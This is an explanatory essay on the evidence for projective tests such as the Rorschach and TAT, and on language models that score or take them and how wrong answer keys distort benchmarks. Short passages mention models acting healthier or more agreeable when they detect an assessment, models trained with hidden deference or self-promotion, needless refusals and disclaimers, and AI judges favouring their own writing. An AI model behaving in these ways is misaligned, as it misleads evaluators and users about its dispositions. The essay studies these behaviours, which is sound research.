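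The choice of evidence had serious consequences for a psychologist whom Garb and colleagues call Dr B. He had lost his licence for a year after a period of drinking and depression, and had to take a set of tests before he could get it back. The examiner described him as "essentially normal" on the MMPI-2 but severely disturbed on the Rorschach, and the licensing board refused to return the licence. Garb checked the scores behind the most damaging statements and found little research to support them, which weakens the possible defence that the Rorschach had detected something the MMPI-2 missed. The report called Dr B "overly complex" based on two scores, and Exner's handbook cited no validity study for one of them. The board settled within days of receiving Garb's analysis, and Dr B got his licence back.

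People disagree about how high a correlation should be, even for the better scores. A 2022 article recommended that courts ideally use only tests with validity well above 0.60. De Ruiter and colleagues replied that the standard Wechsler IQ test would fail this requirement. Adults with reading disorders score 89 on average, 11 points below the general population, which corresponds to a correlation of only 0.34. The median correlation across 708 meta-analytic results on differences between individuals was 0.19. Medical tests averaged 0.36 in a 2001 review, with results ranging from 0.03 to 0.84. The Rorschach's 0.27 is ordinary by these standards, but that doesn't make it accurate enough to decide whether a particular person can practise psychology or keep custody of a child.

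### Stories and hidden motives

The Thematic Apperception Test (TAT) raises the same problem, but one group of its defenders made predictions that could be proved wrong. The test has 31 cards, most showing an ambiguous social scene, and the test-taker makes up a story about each card the examiner presents. In the 1950s the American psychologist David McClelland and his colleagues developed a way to score these stories for the need for achievement.

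McClelland, Koestner and Weinberger argued in 1989 that stories reveal implicit motives, which people don't know they have, while questionnaires reveal the motives people attribute to themselves. The two measures should therefore hardly correlate. McClelland had also expected stories to better predict what people do when their surroundings leave them free to choose, such as how far they get in a career, and questionnaires to better predict how people respond to a structured task that somebody else sets.

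Spangler tested these claims in a 1992 meta-analysis of 105 studies. Stories and questionnaires had an average correlation of only 0.09, as McClelland expected. Their average correlations with behaviour were as follows:

| Outcome | Stories | Questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Career success, income and similar outcomes | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| School performance, measured intelligence and similar outcomes | 0.19 | 0.15 |

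The prediction about careers held, but the one about structured tasks did not, because stories did slightly better there too. Part of the correlation with income may reflect intelligence, which Spangler's analysis did not account for. People with higher IQs tend to score higher on the need for achievement in the TAT and to earn more.

The stories are also an unstable measure. When people retake the test after several weeks, their achievement scores correlate only about 0.30 with their earlier ones. By the attenuation formula, this would limit the correlation with even a perfect criterion to about 0.55. Defenders suggested that people feel obliged to invent new stories the second time. In a 1977 study of the need for power, students told to write similar stories had more stable scores than students told to write different ones (0.61 against 0.27). Another team found the opposite in 1984 (0.38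 against 0.52), and the correlation was almost zero when students received no instruction.

Other users of the TAT can explain any outcome. An interpreter can take violent stories from an aggressive man as confirmation that he is aggressive, and violent stories from a gentle man as a sign that he is aggressive but afraid to show it. Researchers also disagree about what the test should correlate with. Drew Westen and colleagues cited a positive correlation with questionnaires as evidence for their TAT scale, whereas McClelland and others held that such correlations should be close to zero. Either position may suit a particular scale, but its supporters have to commit to it before they see the data.

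The TAT also provides a clear example of reliability without validity. In 1996, Lilienfeld and two other colleagues scored stories for how far into the future the characters looked. The scorers agreed perfectly, with an intraclass correlation of 1.00. Yet the score was almost unrelated to many measures of personality and disorder, and even to other measures of how far into the future people look.

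### What the critics accepted

In 1999 Garb called for psychologists to stop using the Rorschach in clinics and courts until better evidence was available. In 2015 he, Wood and three other critics reviewed the 2013 meta-analyses in *A second look at the validity of widely used Rorschach indices*. They agreed that there was "compelling evidence" for four groups of scores, which they named the cognitive quartet. They wrote that these scores relate to thought disorder and to cognitive ability or impairment, and that they were now comfortable with psychologists using the scores in some applied and research settings.

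The critics changed their minds because of the quality of the review. De Ruiter and colleagues report that the critics called it an unbiased and trustworthy summary of the literature. It used published studies, graded each score separately and reported failures along with successes. Exner's handbook had given the critics much less evidence they could assess. In *Why We Need a Formal Systematic Approach to Validating Psychological Tests*, Mihura, Bombel and colleagues checked the validity findings cited in the handbook and recorded which came from unpublished studies and where the figures differed from the cited source. They still think that psychologists hold the Rorschach to stricter standards than other tests. Mihura and Meyer receive royalties from the R-PAS manual, so the critics' endorsement of their review is more valuable than their own assurances.

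The concession was narrower than some accounts suggest. The critics withdrew the call for a moratorium only "so far as it applies to the Cognitive Quartet", as quoted in *Relationships Between Personality Features and the Rubber Hand Illusion*. Mihura, Meyer and colleagues (2015) omit this limit in *Standards, accuracy, and questions of bias in Rorschach meta-analyses* and write that the critics removed their recommendation for a moratorium on applied use. The part of the concession about thought disorder was also not entirely new, since Garb and colleagues had written in 2002 that distorted perceptions and odd speech on the Rorschach could help detect it.

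These scores probably do well because they require little theory. A person who speaks incoherently about an inkblot is likely to speak incoherently in an interview, and a psychiatrist treats such speech as a symptom. The test therefore gives the scorer a sample of the behaviour being scored. By contrast, an interpreter who infers narcissism from a reflection in a lake has to assume that the image stands for something else.

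The two sides still disagreed about unpublished work. The critics repeated the meta-analyses for four scores with doctoral dissertations included, and found significantly weaker correlations. Mihura and colleagues replied that the critics had made data errors, omitted studies and failed to report whether their coding was reliable, and that many of the dissertations were of poor quality. Dissertations are a reasonable source of negative results, since students usually have to write up whatever they find. But careless measurement also weakens correlations, so the weaker correlations don't by themselves prove that journals published a biased selection.

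### Psychiatric diagnosis as a criterion

All these comparisons assume that the criterion deserves some trust. In many Rorschach studies the criterion is a psychiatric diagnosis, and diagnoses are also hard to validate. *A Critical Overview of the Validity of the Current Concept of Bipolar* explains that a known cause would be the gold standard for showing that a disorder is real, as it is for neurosyphilis, but most psychiatric diagnoses have no known cause. *The future of diagnosis in clinical neurosciences* adds that nobody can establish whether a psychiatric disorder is present without referring to the diagnosis itself. Psychiatrists therefore look at whether people with the same diagnosis share a course of illness, a family history or a response to treatment, which is the same kind of reasoning that Cronbach and Meehl recommended for tests.

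Psychiatrists also disagree about individual patients. The American Psychiatric Association ran field trials for DSM-5, the 2013 edition of its diagnostic manual, in which two clinicians interviewed the same patient separately within about two weeks. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder, 0.56 for bipolar I disorder, 0.46 for schizophrenia, 0.28 for major depression and 0.20 for generalised anxiety disorder. If we treat 0.28 as the reliability of a depression diagnosis, even a perfect test would correlate only about 0.53 with one clinician's diagnosis.

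Flaws in the diagnoses may therefore explain some of the Depression Index's failure. They can't explain all of it, because the MMPI had a correlation of 0.33 with diagnoses of depression, and adding the index barely improved the prediction. Researchers can also use structured interviews, which tend to be more reliable than ordinary diagnostic practice. De Ruiter and colleagues report an average reliability of 0.63 for a broad group of psychological and psychiatric measures that includes structured interviews.

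A diagnosis can also make a test look better than it is if the person making the diagnosis has already seen the test result. This is called criterion contamination. Suppose half the patients are depressed and an index is no better than a coin toss at identifying them. A psychiatrist who hasn't seen the index will agree with it on about 50% of patients. If another psychiatrist bases her diagnosis on the index for one patient in five, she will agree with it on all of those patients and half of the rest, or 60% altogether. That is a kappa of 0.20, the same as clinicians in the field trials achieved for generalised anxiety disorder. The index now appears to have some validity, even though using it has only made her diagnoses less accurate.

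Researchers can prevent this by keeping the test results from the diagnostician. In ordinary practice, however, psychologists are taught to combine all the evidence. Garb and colleagues dispute the view, held by many psychologists, that this protects against a bad test. If a worthless score happens to match the interview, the psychologist becomes more confident for no good reason, and if it doesn't match, she may doubt a sound conclusion.

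A harder problem arises when a test and a diagnosis draw on the same information. Weiner argued that the MMPI has an unfair advantage when diagnosis is the criterion, because questionnaires and diagnostic interviews both depend on what patients say about themselves. Lilienfeld and colleagues answered that clinicians also use records, observation and other people's accounts. They added that the Rorschach can benefit in the same way, since strange speech affects both its Schizophrenia Index and a diagnosis of schizophrenia. In their view, the overlap does not distort the comparison if the shared information is accurate. But the dispute shows that diagnosis does not fit neatly into either self-report or outside assessment. Hiller's results group it with self-report as a criterion that favours the MMPI, whereas the 2013 review counted it as external.

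### How experts can agree on signs that don't work

If the evidence for so many scores was weak, why did experienced clinicians believe in them? In 1967 the American psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman offered an explanation based on the Draw-a-Person test, in which a patient draws a human figure. They asked clinicians which features of a drawing went with which symptoms, and their answers were similar. Many reported, for example, that suspicious patients draw unusual eyes.

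The Chapmans then showed 45 drawings to students who knew nothing about the test. Each drawing came with statements about the symptoms of the person who had supposedly made it, but the Chapmans had paired drawings and symptoms at random. The students nevertheless reported many of the same relations as the clinicians, including the one between suspicion and eyes. The Chapmans called this illusory correlation. People already associate eyes with suspicion, so they notice and remember the cases that fit.

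Their 1969 study applied the idea to the Rorschach. At the time, psychiatry classified homosexuality as a disorder, and clinicians looked for signs of it in the inkblots. The Chapmans asked 32 clinicians what they had seen in their own practice. Most named signs that had an obvious association with homosexuality but that research had found invalid, such as seeing women's clothing. They rarely mentioned two less obvious signs that research supported, one of which was seeing a monster in a particular blot. Students who saw invented answers paired with invented patients "found" the same invalid signs. Even when the Chapmans made the valid signs correlate with homosexuality in the materials, the students tended to miss the correlation.

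If an evaluator used those clinicians' judgments as reference labels, the labels would be fairly reliable, because the clinicians shared the same associations. Untrained students, who made the same associations, would score well, and someone who had learned the valid signs would score badly. More clinical experience would not correct the labels, since the clinicians thought experience had taught them the signs they used.

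Such beliefs can last a long time. Garb and colleagues wrote in 2002 that clinicians still commonly interpreted a small drawing as a sign of depression, which is unlikely to be correct. In 2018 the European Court of Justice ruled on a Hungarian case in which a psychologist had used projective tests, including the Rorschach, to assess an asylum seeker's claim that he was gay. De Ruiter and colleagues, who defend the use of the Rorschach in court, agree with its critics that this use was inappropriate.

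### Rare conditions

A sign that appears in 80% of disturbed patients and 20% of others is right 80% of the time when half the patients are disturbed but, as noted earlier, only about 17% of the time when 5% are. Paul Meehl and Albert Rosen set out the general problem in 1955. The calculation needs the test's sensitivity, which is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, and its specificity, which is the share of people without it whom the test clears. It also needs the prevalence, or how common the condition is:

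share of positive results that are correct = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Sensitivity and specificity are both 80% in that example. At a prevalence of 5% there are 19 healthy people for every person with the condition, so false alarms outnumber correct detections by almost five to one.

Real projective tests may be less accurate than this. Garb and colleagues describe a study of a drawing test for screening children for emotional disturbance. The study compared 54 ordinary pupils with 54 who had conduct or oppositional disorders, and the test correctly classified 77.8% of the ordinary pupils and 48.2% of those with disorders. At that accuracy, about 68% of the children it flagged would have a disorder if the two groups were equal in size, as they were in the study. In a school where 5% of children have a disorder, only about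 10% of those flagged would have one.

Meehl and Rosen also showed that using a valid test can produce more errors than ignoring it. The test with 80% sensitivity and specificity classifies 80% of people correctly at any prevalence. If only 5% have the condition, a psychologist who calls everyone healthy is right 95% of the time. Judged by total errors, the test is worth using only when prevalence is between 20% and 80%.

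Declaring everybody healthy finds nobody who needs help, so the number of errors isn't the only thing that matters. At 5% prevalence, a negative result from the same test is right almost 99% of the time. A school could reasonably use the test to choose which children to interview, provided that nobody treats a positive result as a diagnosis.

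## Language models that score projective tests, and models that take them

Some psychologists give a projective test to a person and have a language model code the answers. Other researchers give the test to the model and read its answers for signs of a personality. Psychologists have compared scores from patients' answers with patients' behaviour for decades, so researchers who use a model to code those answers mainly need to show that it codes them as a trained person would. Nobody has comparable evidence of what the score means when a model takes the test.

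### A model as the scorer

Pimentel and Meyer (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Coders in Psychological Assessment*, propose a series of checks for language models that code test answers. They tried the checks on Morbid Content, a Rorschach code for answers in which something is damaged ("a butterfly with a broken wing") or unhappy ("a sad dog"). Morbid Content is one of the better-supported scores; its average correlation with external criteria was 0.29 in the 2013 review.

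Their program runs two AI agents in sequence. The first puts the transcript of an answer into a standard form. The second gives its reasons and then decides whether the answer is morbid. The program starts a new session for each answer, so a mistake on one can't affect the next.

Only about 5% of answers are morbid, so a model that never assigned the code would be right about 95% of the time. Pimentel and Meyer therefore first tried nine models on a set of 60 answers, half of them morbid. They dropped three models for ignoring the required format, giving too little detail or running too slowly. Of the remaining six, GPT-4.1 had the highest kappa, at 0.72, while GPT-4.1 Nano missed half the morbid answers. They chose GPT-4.1 Mini, which did nearly as well as GPT-4.1 and cost 80% less.

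They then read the disagreements between the model and the human coders and revised the prompt. With early versions, the model coded any fire or explosion as morbid, so they added a rule that some object must be damaged. Blood now counted only if it implied an injury. Once most of the remaining disagreements were borderline cases, they froze the prompt.

The final test used a separate archive from a Chicago hospital, with 84 patient records and 2,176 answers, and left the morbid answers at their natural frequency of about 9%. In three runs, kappa for individual answers was 0.72 to 0.74. The model flagged about 80% of the answers that the assessors had coded as morbid, and about 70% of all the answers it flagged had that code. Agreement on the total for each record was much higher, with an intraclass correlation of 0.94 to 0.95. Agreement between the three runs was 0.97 to 0.99.

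To judge the model against human coders, Pimentel and Meyer compare their kappas with earlier figures of 0.90 for experienced coders, 0.81 for students and 0.72 for records in which researchers had deliberately corrupted 30% of the codes. On single answers the model is closest to the corrupted records, but its totals are as reliable as an expert's because many of the errors cancel out. Pimentel and Meyer suggest that a psychologist could check only the two to four answers the model flags in a typical record instead of reading all 20 to 30. That would save time, but the psychologist would not see the fifth of morbid answers that the model misses.

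Content filters cause a smaller problem. The model provider's filter at first blocked several dozen answers, and four or five per run still failed after the researchers had it turned off. Most of these contained extreme content or apparent personal details. So few missing answers hardly affect these results, but a filter that removes the most violent or sexual answers introduces a systematic error, and a clinician may particularly need to see those answers.

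### What agreement with the coders leaves open

The study shows that a cheap model can closely reproduce trained coders' totals for one code with fairly clear rules. If the totals are nearly the same, any evidence or doubts about the human score also apply to the model's score.

Pimentel and Meyer also compared the totals with five MMPI-2 scales for depression, anxiety and similar feelings. The average correlation was 0.66 for the model and 0.61 for the assessors. These figures are far above the usual 0.08 between Rorschach scores and self-report because of how the sample was chosen. Of the 362 patients in the archive who had taken both tests, an earlier study had picked out 87 who approached the two in a similar way, and the researchers had full transcripts for 84 of them. They already knew that the human-coded score correlated strongly with the MMPI-2 in this group. The sample is therefore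 reasonable for checking whether the model's scores preserve a known relation, but poor for estimating how well Morbid Content indicates distress in patients generally.

The model's slightly higher correlations don't prove that it codes better than people, because, as Pimentel and Meyer warn, the gain could come from a change in what the code measures. For example, a model that reacted to any gloomy wording might match a depression questionnaire more closely while applying the rule about damaged objects less faithfully. Researchers could check this by taking the records on which the model and the assessors disagree most and testing whose totals better predict something outside both tests, such as nurses' observations or the later course of the illness. They would also need unselected patients from other hospitals.

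Pimentel and Meyer acknowledge that they tested one code on one archive. Both have ties to R-PAS, where Pimentel holds a research post.

### Chatbots looking at inkblots

In *Human Shadows in Machine Minds*, Csigó and Cserey (2026) gave the Rorschach to three chatbots. They showed each one the ten standard cards once, through its public interface, and coded the answers together using Exner's system. Only GPT-4o gave usable answers to the standard question. Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking needed another prompt, which asked them to respond "as a human test-taker".

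| Number of answers | GPT-4o | Grok 3 | Gemini 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 15 | 10 | 20 |
| Using the whole blot | 13 | 9 | 4 |
| With human movement | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Based on colour alone | 1 | 0 | 5 |

Csigó and Cserey write that many answers based on colour alone may point to poor control of emotion in a human patient, possibly even a borderline personality. GPT-4o and Grok 3 often mentioned masks and costumes, which a Hungarian scoring system counts towards a paranoia scale. The researchers thought the answers would suggest paranoid sensitivity and narcissistic fantasies if they came from a patient. They also asked a model from Anthropic to interpret the transcripts, and it described playful curiosity and well-controlled emotion. They considered this interpretation biased. The model miscounted some of the answers, which is a good reason not to use it to code them. But no independent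 evidence about the chatbots supports the researchers' interpretation over the model's.

Csigó and Cserey attribute the chatbots' answers to training data, conversational habits and safety policies. They don't claim that the chatbots are paranoid, and they say that clinical interpretations don't directly apply to language models. They also conclude that the answers depart from typical human patterns, although they had no human comparison group.

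Applying human norms to a machine requires what psychologists call measurement invariance. *Position* (2025), which argues for tests designed specifically for AI, explains that a test is invariant across two groups if its items measure the same thing in both, so that the same level of a trait leads to the same expected answers. Researchers can check this by estimating how answers depend on the trait in each group and comparing the estimates. Without such a check, Gemini's five colour answers can't be read as a sign of impulsiveness, even if the same answers were a good sign of it in people. Invariance already looks doubtful for some questionnaires. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (Ye et al., 2025) cites research indicating that key factors of HEXACO, a standard personality questionnaire, may be absent in language models.

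The prompt's wording also affects how the answers can be interpreted. Grok 3 said that one card reminded it of art projects "we did in school". In a patient with no such memory, this would be a confabulation, but the prompt instructed Grok to answer as a human. GPT-4o received a different prompt from Grok and Gemini, which complicates comparing it with them. Grok and Gemini received the same prompt, so its wording can't explain why they used the blots so differently. A second run might have given different results, since Grok's 30% for human movement represents just three answers. GPT-4o also showed familiarity with the test. Csigó and Cserey acknowledge most of these limits and recommend repeated runs, new inkblots and a human comparison group.

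### Stories written and scored by models

Dzega, Elyashar and colleagues (2026) used many more models and repetitions in *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests*. They showed seven TAT pictures to 15 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families. Each model wrote three stories per picture for each of three wordings of the instructions, for a total of 63 stories per model and 945 in all. The scoring system, SCORS-G, rates stories from 1 to 7 on eight dimensions, such as how complex the characters are and how they handle aggression. Higher ratings indicate healthier functioning.

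This was too much for human experts to score, so the researchers used other models as raters. They chose four that agreed well with each other (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5) and compared their ratings with expert ratings of 90 stories from the SCORS-G guidelines. The models' rank correlations with the experts were 0.60 to 0.68, and their ratings differed from the experts' by about 0.6 points on average. Dzega and colleagues call this highly consistent with human experts. That seems generous, because correlations of this size leave more than half of the variation in the experts' rankings unexplained, although some of that variation must come from inconsistency among the experts.

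All four raters were also test-takers, and AI judges can favour their own writing. GPT-5 received the highest average, 6.7, but GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet received only 5.8 and 5.6, so favouritism can't explain the whole ranking. A shared preference, perhaps for polished prose, would be harder to detect because it would make the raters agree more. Trained people could check for this by scoring a random sample of the models' stories without knowing which model wrote each one.

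The models scored highest, at 6.23 to 6.36, on understanding why people act as they do, the complexity of their characters, and a coherent sense of self. In people, the first two correlate with intelligence. Newer and larger models generally did better, which Dzega and colleagues relate to the finding that more capable models write richer stories. The scores may therefore measure storytelling skill more than anything like a personality.

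Scores were lowest for moral concern, self-esteem and aggression, at 4.92 to 5.54. Dzega and colleagues conclude in the abstract that the models "consistently fail to perceive and regulate aggression", but they are more cautious in the discussion. Safety training may lead models to avoid hostile content, or models may give agreeable answers because they can detect that they are being assessed. The researchers say their design can't separate this avoidance from a real inability to portray aggression.

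The scale itself may provide a more mundane explanation. *GenPT* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also uses SCORS-G, and has its scoring model enter a neutral 4 when a story contains no evidence on a dimension. If Dzega's raters followed a similar rule, every story in which nobody got angry would have pulled the aggression score down towards 4.

The wording of the instructions made little difference overall, which counts in the study's favour. It detectably affected two of the eight dimensions, and the average differences were below one point, although some individual models changed on up to five dimensions. Two pictures with themes of danger and isolation produced the lowest scores, as they do in people. The ratings therefore respond to what is in the stories, but this result is evidence about the pictures, not about any one model.

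### New pictures and invented patients

Memorised material is a problem for any test of this kind. Kundu and Goswami, in *AI Through the Human Lens* (2025), recommended the TAT for language models partly because its images were not widely available online. Wang and colleagues tested that assumption by asking four models about the classic cards. When asked directly where a picture came from, GPT-4o showed no clear signs of recognition 21% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 10%, and a small Qwen model 93%. In one example, Gemini identified a picture as Card 12F and listed its usual interpretations. This example is not a clean test, because the answer also mentions GenPT by name, so Gemini presumably had information about the project.

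To get around this, Wang and colleagues used image generators to make new pictures and inkblots, which psychologists and artists reviewed, and added a set of unfinished sentences. In each session, a model plays one of 15 anime characters or one of 15 people whose profiles include ratings of depression and suicide risk from 0 to 3. In that role, it responds to eight pictures and ten inkblots and completes 20 sentences. Another model scores the answers and then estimates the character's personality type or level of risk. The researchers ran this step with three small models, Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Intern-S1-mini, using the same answers for each.

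GenPT therefore has a criterion that the other two studies lack, the label attached to the character. A correct estimate shows that the model played the character recognisably, which is useful for building simulated patients to train therapists, but it does not reveal the model's own disposition.

The new inkblots also create a problem for one of GenPT's Rorschach scores, which depends on how common an answer is among people and how well it fits the blot. Nobody has collected norms for the new blots, and the scoring model receives only the text of the answers, so it has to judge their fit without the image.

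Wang and colleagues compared GenPT with standard questionnaires that the same characters filled in. The questionnaires were better at recovering personality, with 37% of trait levels correct against 24% to 33% for GenPT. For mental health risk the results were mixed:

| Characters with the correct level, out of 15 | Questionnaire | GenPT, Qwen3-8B | GenPT, Phi-4-mini | GenPT, Intern-S1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
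| Depression | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Suicide risk | 3 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Someone picking one of the four levels at random would get six or more right about 15% of the time. Wang and colleagues argue that GenPT's advantage on these risks doesn't depend on which model does the scoring. The table doesn't support this for suicide risk, where one scoring model did worse than the questionnaire.

Their main argument for the method concerns bias. They repeated the tests after telling the characters that they were in a job interview or a confidential counselling session. On the suicide questionnaire, 71% of the answers that changed in the job interview moved in the healthy direction, as did 88% of those that changed in the counselling session. This suggests that the models were presenting the characters as healthier than before. GenPT's estimates mostly did not shift consistently in either direction, although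 82% of the changes in one scoring model's depression estimates were towards health in the job interview.

However, GenPT's estimates of risk hardly agreed with its own earlier estimates for the same characters. Across both risks, both settings and all three scoring models, kappa ranged from −0.42 to 0.05, and ten of the twelve values were below zero. Random estimates would also show no bias in either direction. Under the paper's own scheme, low agreement without a consistent direction counts as noise. Wang and colleagues attribute the low kappas to having only one label per character. A small sample makes kappa imprecise, but it doesn't explain why none of the twelve values was clearly above zero.

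The most promising result comes from a third condition, in which a counsellor first helped the character cope with their problems. With Qwen3-8B as the scoring model, the average depression estimate shifted by 0.80 on the four-level scale, compared with 0.08 for the questionnaire. It would be valuable to have a test that responds to real changes in circumstances but is unaffected by pressure to look good. With the other two scoring models, however, the estimate shifted by only 0.07 and 0.00. All three models scored the same answers, so the difference comes from the scoring. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this sensitivity depends on the scoring model, and they recommend GenPT as a complement to questionnaires.

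### What would show that a story reveals a disposition

A disposition is a tendency to behave in certain ways, so the obvious criterion for a test of one is how the model behaves outside the test. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) applied this criterion to questionnaires. Each of the 25 models answered 300 questions 30 times. The questions covered habits specific to language models, such as needless refusals and disclaimers. Contreras also collected 2,500 of the models' responses to ordinary requests and had 151 people rate a sample of them.

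The questionnaire was highly reliable, with an internal consistency of at least 0.93 on each of its five scales. Yet the models' descriptions of themselves had an average correlation of only 0.09 with people's ratings of their behaviour. For caution, the correlation was slightly negative. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality also had weak or negative correlations with models' behaviour.

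Contreras's results also show why AI raters shouldn't supply the only criterion. On the scale for adapting to the user and engaging with the request, the models' self-descriptions correlated 0.53 with ratings by AI judges but 0.18 with ratings by people. The difference is barely statistically significant, but it suggests that models can agree with each other about a trait that people don't see. Dzega's study could not have detected this because models both wrote and rated the stories.

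The failure of questionnaires is a reason to try indirect tests, but it may have a simpler remedy. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) examines whether the fault lies in broad traits such as the Big Five, which predict human behaviour only to a limited extent. Contreras avoided human traits and still found a gap, but Contreras's five scales are also broad, so questions about one specific behaviour might do better.

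Researchers could test more directly whether stories reveal a model's dispositions by using models whose dispositions they already know. *AuditBench* (2026) describes a set of models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong or subtly promoting themselves. An investigator could have these models, and copies without the training, write stories about new pictures, then ask human scorers to pick out the deferential models from the stories alone. The scorers would have to decide beforehand what counts as a deferential story. They would also have to do better than someone who asked the models whether they defer to users, or the stories would add nothing to a much simpler test.

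## How wrong labels distort a measured score

An investigator who trains a hidden behaviour into a model knows the right answer, but most evaluators rely on an answer key that someone else wrote, and some of its answers will be wrong. How much these errors distort a model's score depends on how many there are and whether they are correlated with the model's answers.

### Random mistakes shrink the gaps between models

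Suppose a fraction e of the labels on a yes/no test are wrong, and these mistakes are unrelated to the model's own. A model with true accuracy a can match a label in two ways. Either both are right, which happens on a(1 − e) of the items, or both are wrong, which happens on (1 − a)e of them. On a yes/no question, two wrong answers are always the same answer. So:

observed accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

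If a task has two possible labels and a random 10% of the reference labels are wrong, a model that is right 95% of the time scores 86%, and one that is right 85% of the time scores 78%. A perfect model scores only 90%. The better model's lead shrinks from ten points to eight. In general, if a fraction e of the labels is wrong at random, the difference between two models' scores is multiplied by 1 − 2e. The better model still scores higher as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. When half are wrong, every model scores 50%.

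These are expected scores, so on a short test the worse model can still score higher by luck, and the smaller gap makes that more likely. An evaluator who gives both models the same questions needs about 1.6 times as many questions as before to tell these two models apart with the same confidence.

The formula also implies that if 10% of the labels are wrong at random, no model should score much above 90% on a long test. A model that scores 97% is probably matching some of the wrong labels.

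### Mistakes that a model can copy

Now suppose the same 10% of labels are wrong, but the errors follow a pattern that one model has learned. This model is right on every correctly labelled item and matches the wrong label on the rest, so it scores 100%. A perfect model still scores 90%, which means the less accurate model ranks higher.

If a share e of the labels on a yes/no test are wrong, and a model matches a share c of those wrong labels, its score minus its true accuracy is e(2c − 1). The score is therefore too high if the model matches more than half of the wrong labels and too low if it matches fewer. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong. Model A is right on 95% of the correctly labelled items and matches 80% of the wrong labels, while model B is right on 97% and matches 10%. A scores 93.5% and B scores 88.3%, but their true accuracies are 87.5% and 96.3%.

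Extra labels reduce only random error. If three raters each make independent mistakes on 10% of items, their majority vote is wrong on 2.8% of items, and with five raters it is wrong on less than 1%. If all the raters follow the same mistaken rule, and that rule mislabels 10% of items, the majority vote is wrong on those items however many raters there are.

### An accurate label for the wrong thing

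An accurate label can also mislead if it records something other than what the evaluator cares about. American health systems want to offer extra nursing and appointments to the patients with the greatest medical needs, and they use software to choose those patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used program that predicted each patient's health-care costs instead of medical needs.

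Judged by its own label, cost, the program treated Black and White patients alike. Among patients with a mid-range risk score, Black patients later cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. But at the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues traced the difference to spending. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions, because people who have trouble getting care have smaller bills. The program did not use race as an input, and rechecking the bills would not have revealed the problem, which came from using cost to represent health need.

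The researchers then trained new predictors on the hospital's data, changing only the label. One predicted total cost. Another predicted avoidable cost, meaning the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays. For each, they looked at the 3% of patients with the highest predicted risk:

| Label used in training | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
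|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |

The first predictor is better than the second at finding expensive patients but worse at finding sick ones. The Society of Actuaries evaluated ten such programs by how accurately they predicted cost, which favours the first kind. A third predictor, trained on the number of active chronic conditions, raised the share of Black patients in the top group to 26.7%.

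A count of diagnosed conditions is itself an imperfect label, since a person who rarely sees a doctor collects fewer diagnoses. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore compared blood pressure and laboratory results, which also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* holds that a conventional check of construct or predictive validity would have approved cost as a label. That is true of a check that only measures how well the program predicts spending. But comparing the score with several independent signs of illness exposed the problem, and such a comparison is what Cronbach and Meehl meant by construct validation. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on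 a label that combined cost with health.

### What auditors have found in answer keys

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, audited ten popular test sets of images, text and sound. They used trained models to predict each item's label and flagged the items where the prediction most strongly contradicted the given label. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged item, or each item in a sample of them for the largest sets. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers upheld it. On average, about half of the flagged labels were wrong, so the error rate across the ten sets was at least 3.3%. It ranged from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to about 10% for a set of quick sketches.

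Correcting the labels in ImageNet, a large set of photographs, hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 models. But the ranking nearly reversed on just the mislabelled photographs with a clear correction. NASNet, a large model, came first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a small model, went from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at learning the labellers' systematic mistakes, though they leave the cause open.

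The way they chose the photographs may explain part of the reversal. They flagged ImageNet labels using the predictions of the model ResNet-50, and they counted a correction as clear only if the workers accepted the model's alternative label. Models similar to ResNet-50 were therefore likely to do well on the corrected labels. ResNet-50 itself rose from 20th place to second, and the new leader, ResNet-18, belongs to the same family.

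Auditors have since found higher error rates in some harder tests. One is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from many subjects. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had outside experts check every question and answer, and compared the answers with repeated attempts by several AI models. Their own experts made the final decisions, accepting 668 items unchanged, repairing 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain, usually because experts disagreed or the question needed rarer expertise. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on items whose question or answer had been wrong.

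Not all of that gain shows that the models had been right all along. Zhai and colleagues also rewrote faulty questions, and supplying a missing condition can make a question easier. They used AI models to find and repair errors, which could have biased some corrections towards answers that models tend to give, although the experts made the final decisions.

Some answer keys contain mistakes because software helped to write them. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes a test of medical calculations in which GPT-4 had extracted some of the figures from patients' notes. In one case it seems to have confused haemoglobin with albumin, another blood protein, and recorded a physiologically impossible value. In another, faulty code counted part of a coma score twice. A third question asked for a correction for high blood sugar in a patient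 whose blood sugar was low. The best response was that the question had no answer, but it would have been marked wrong.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

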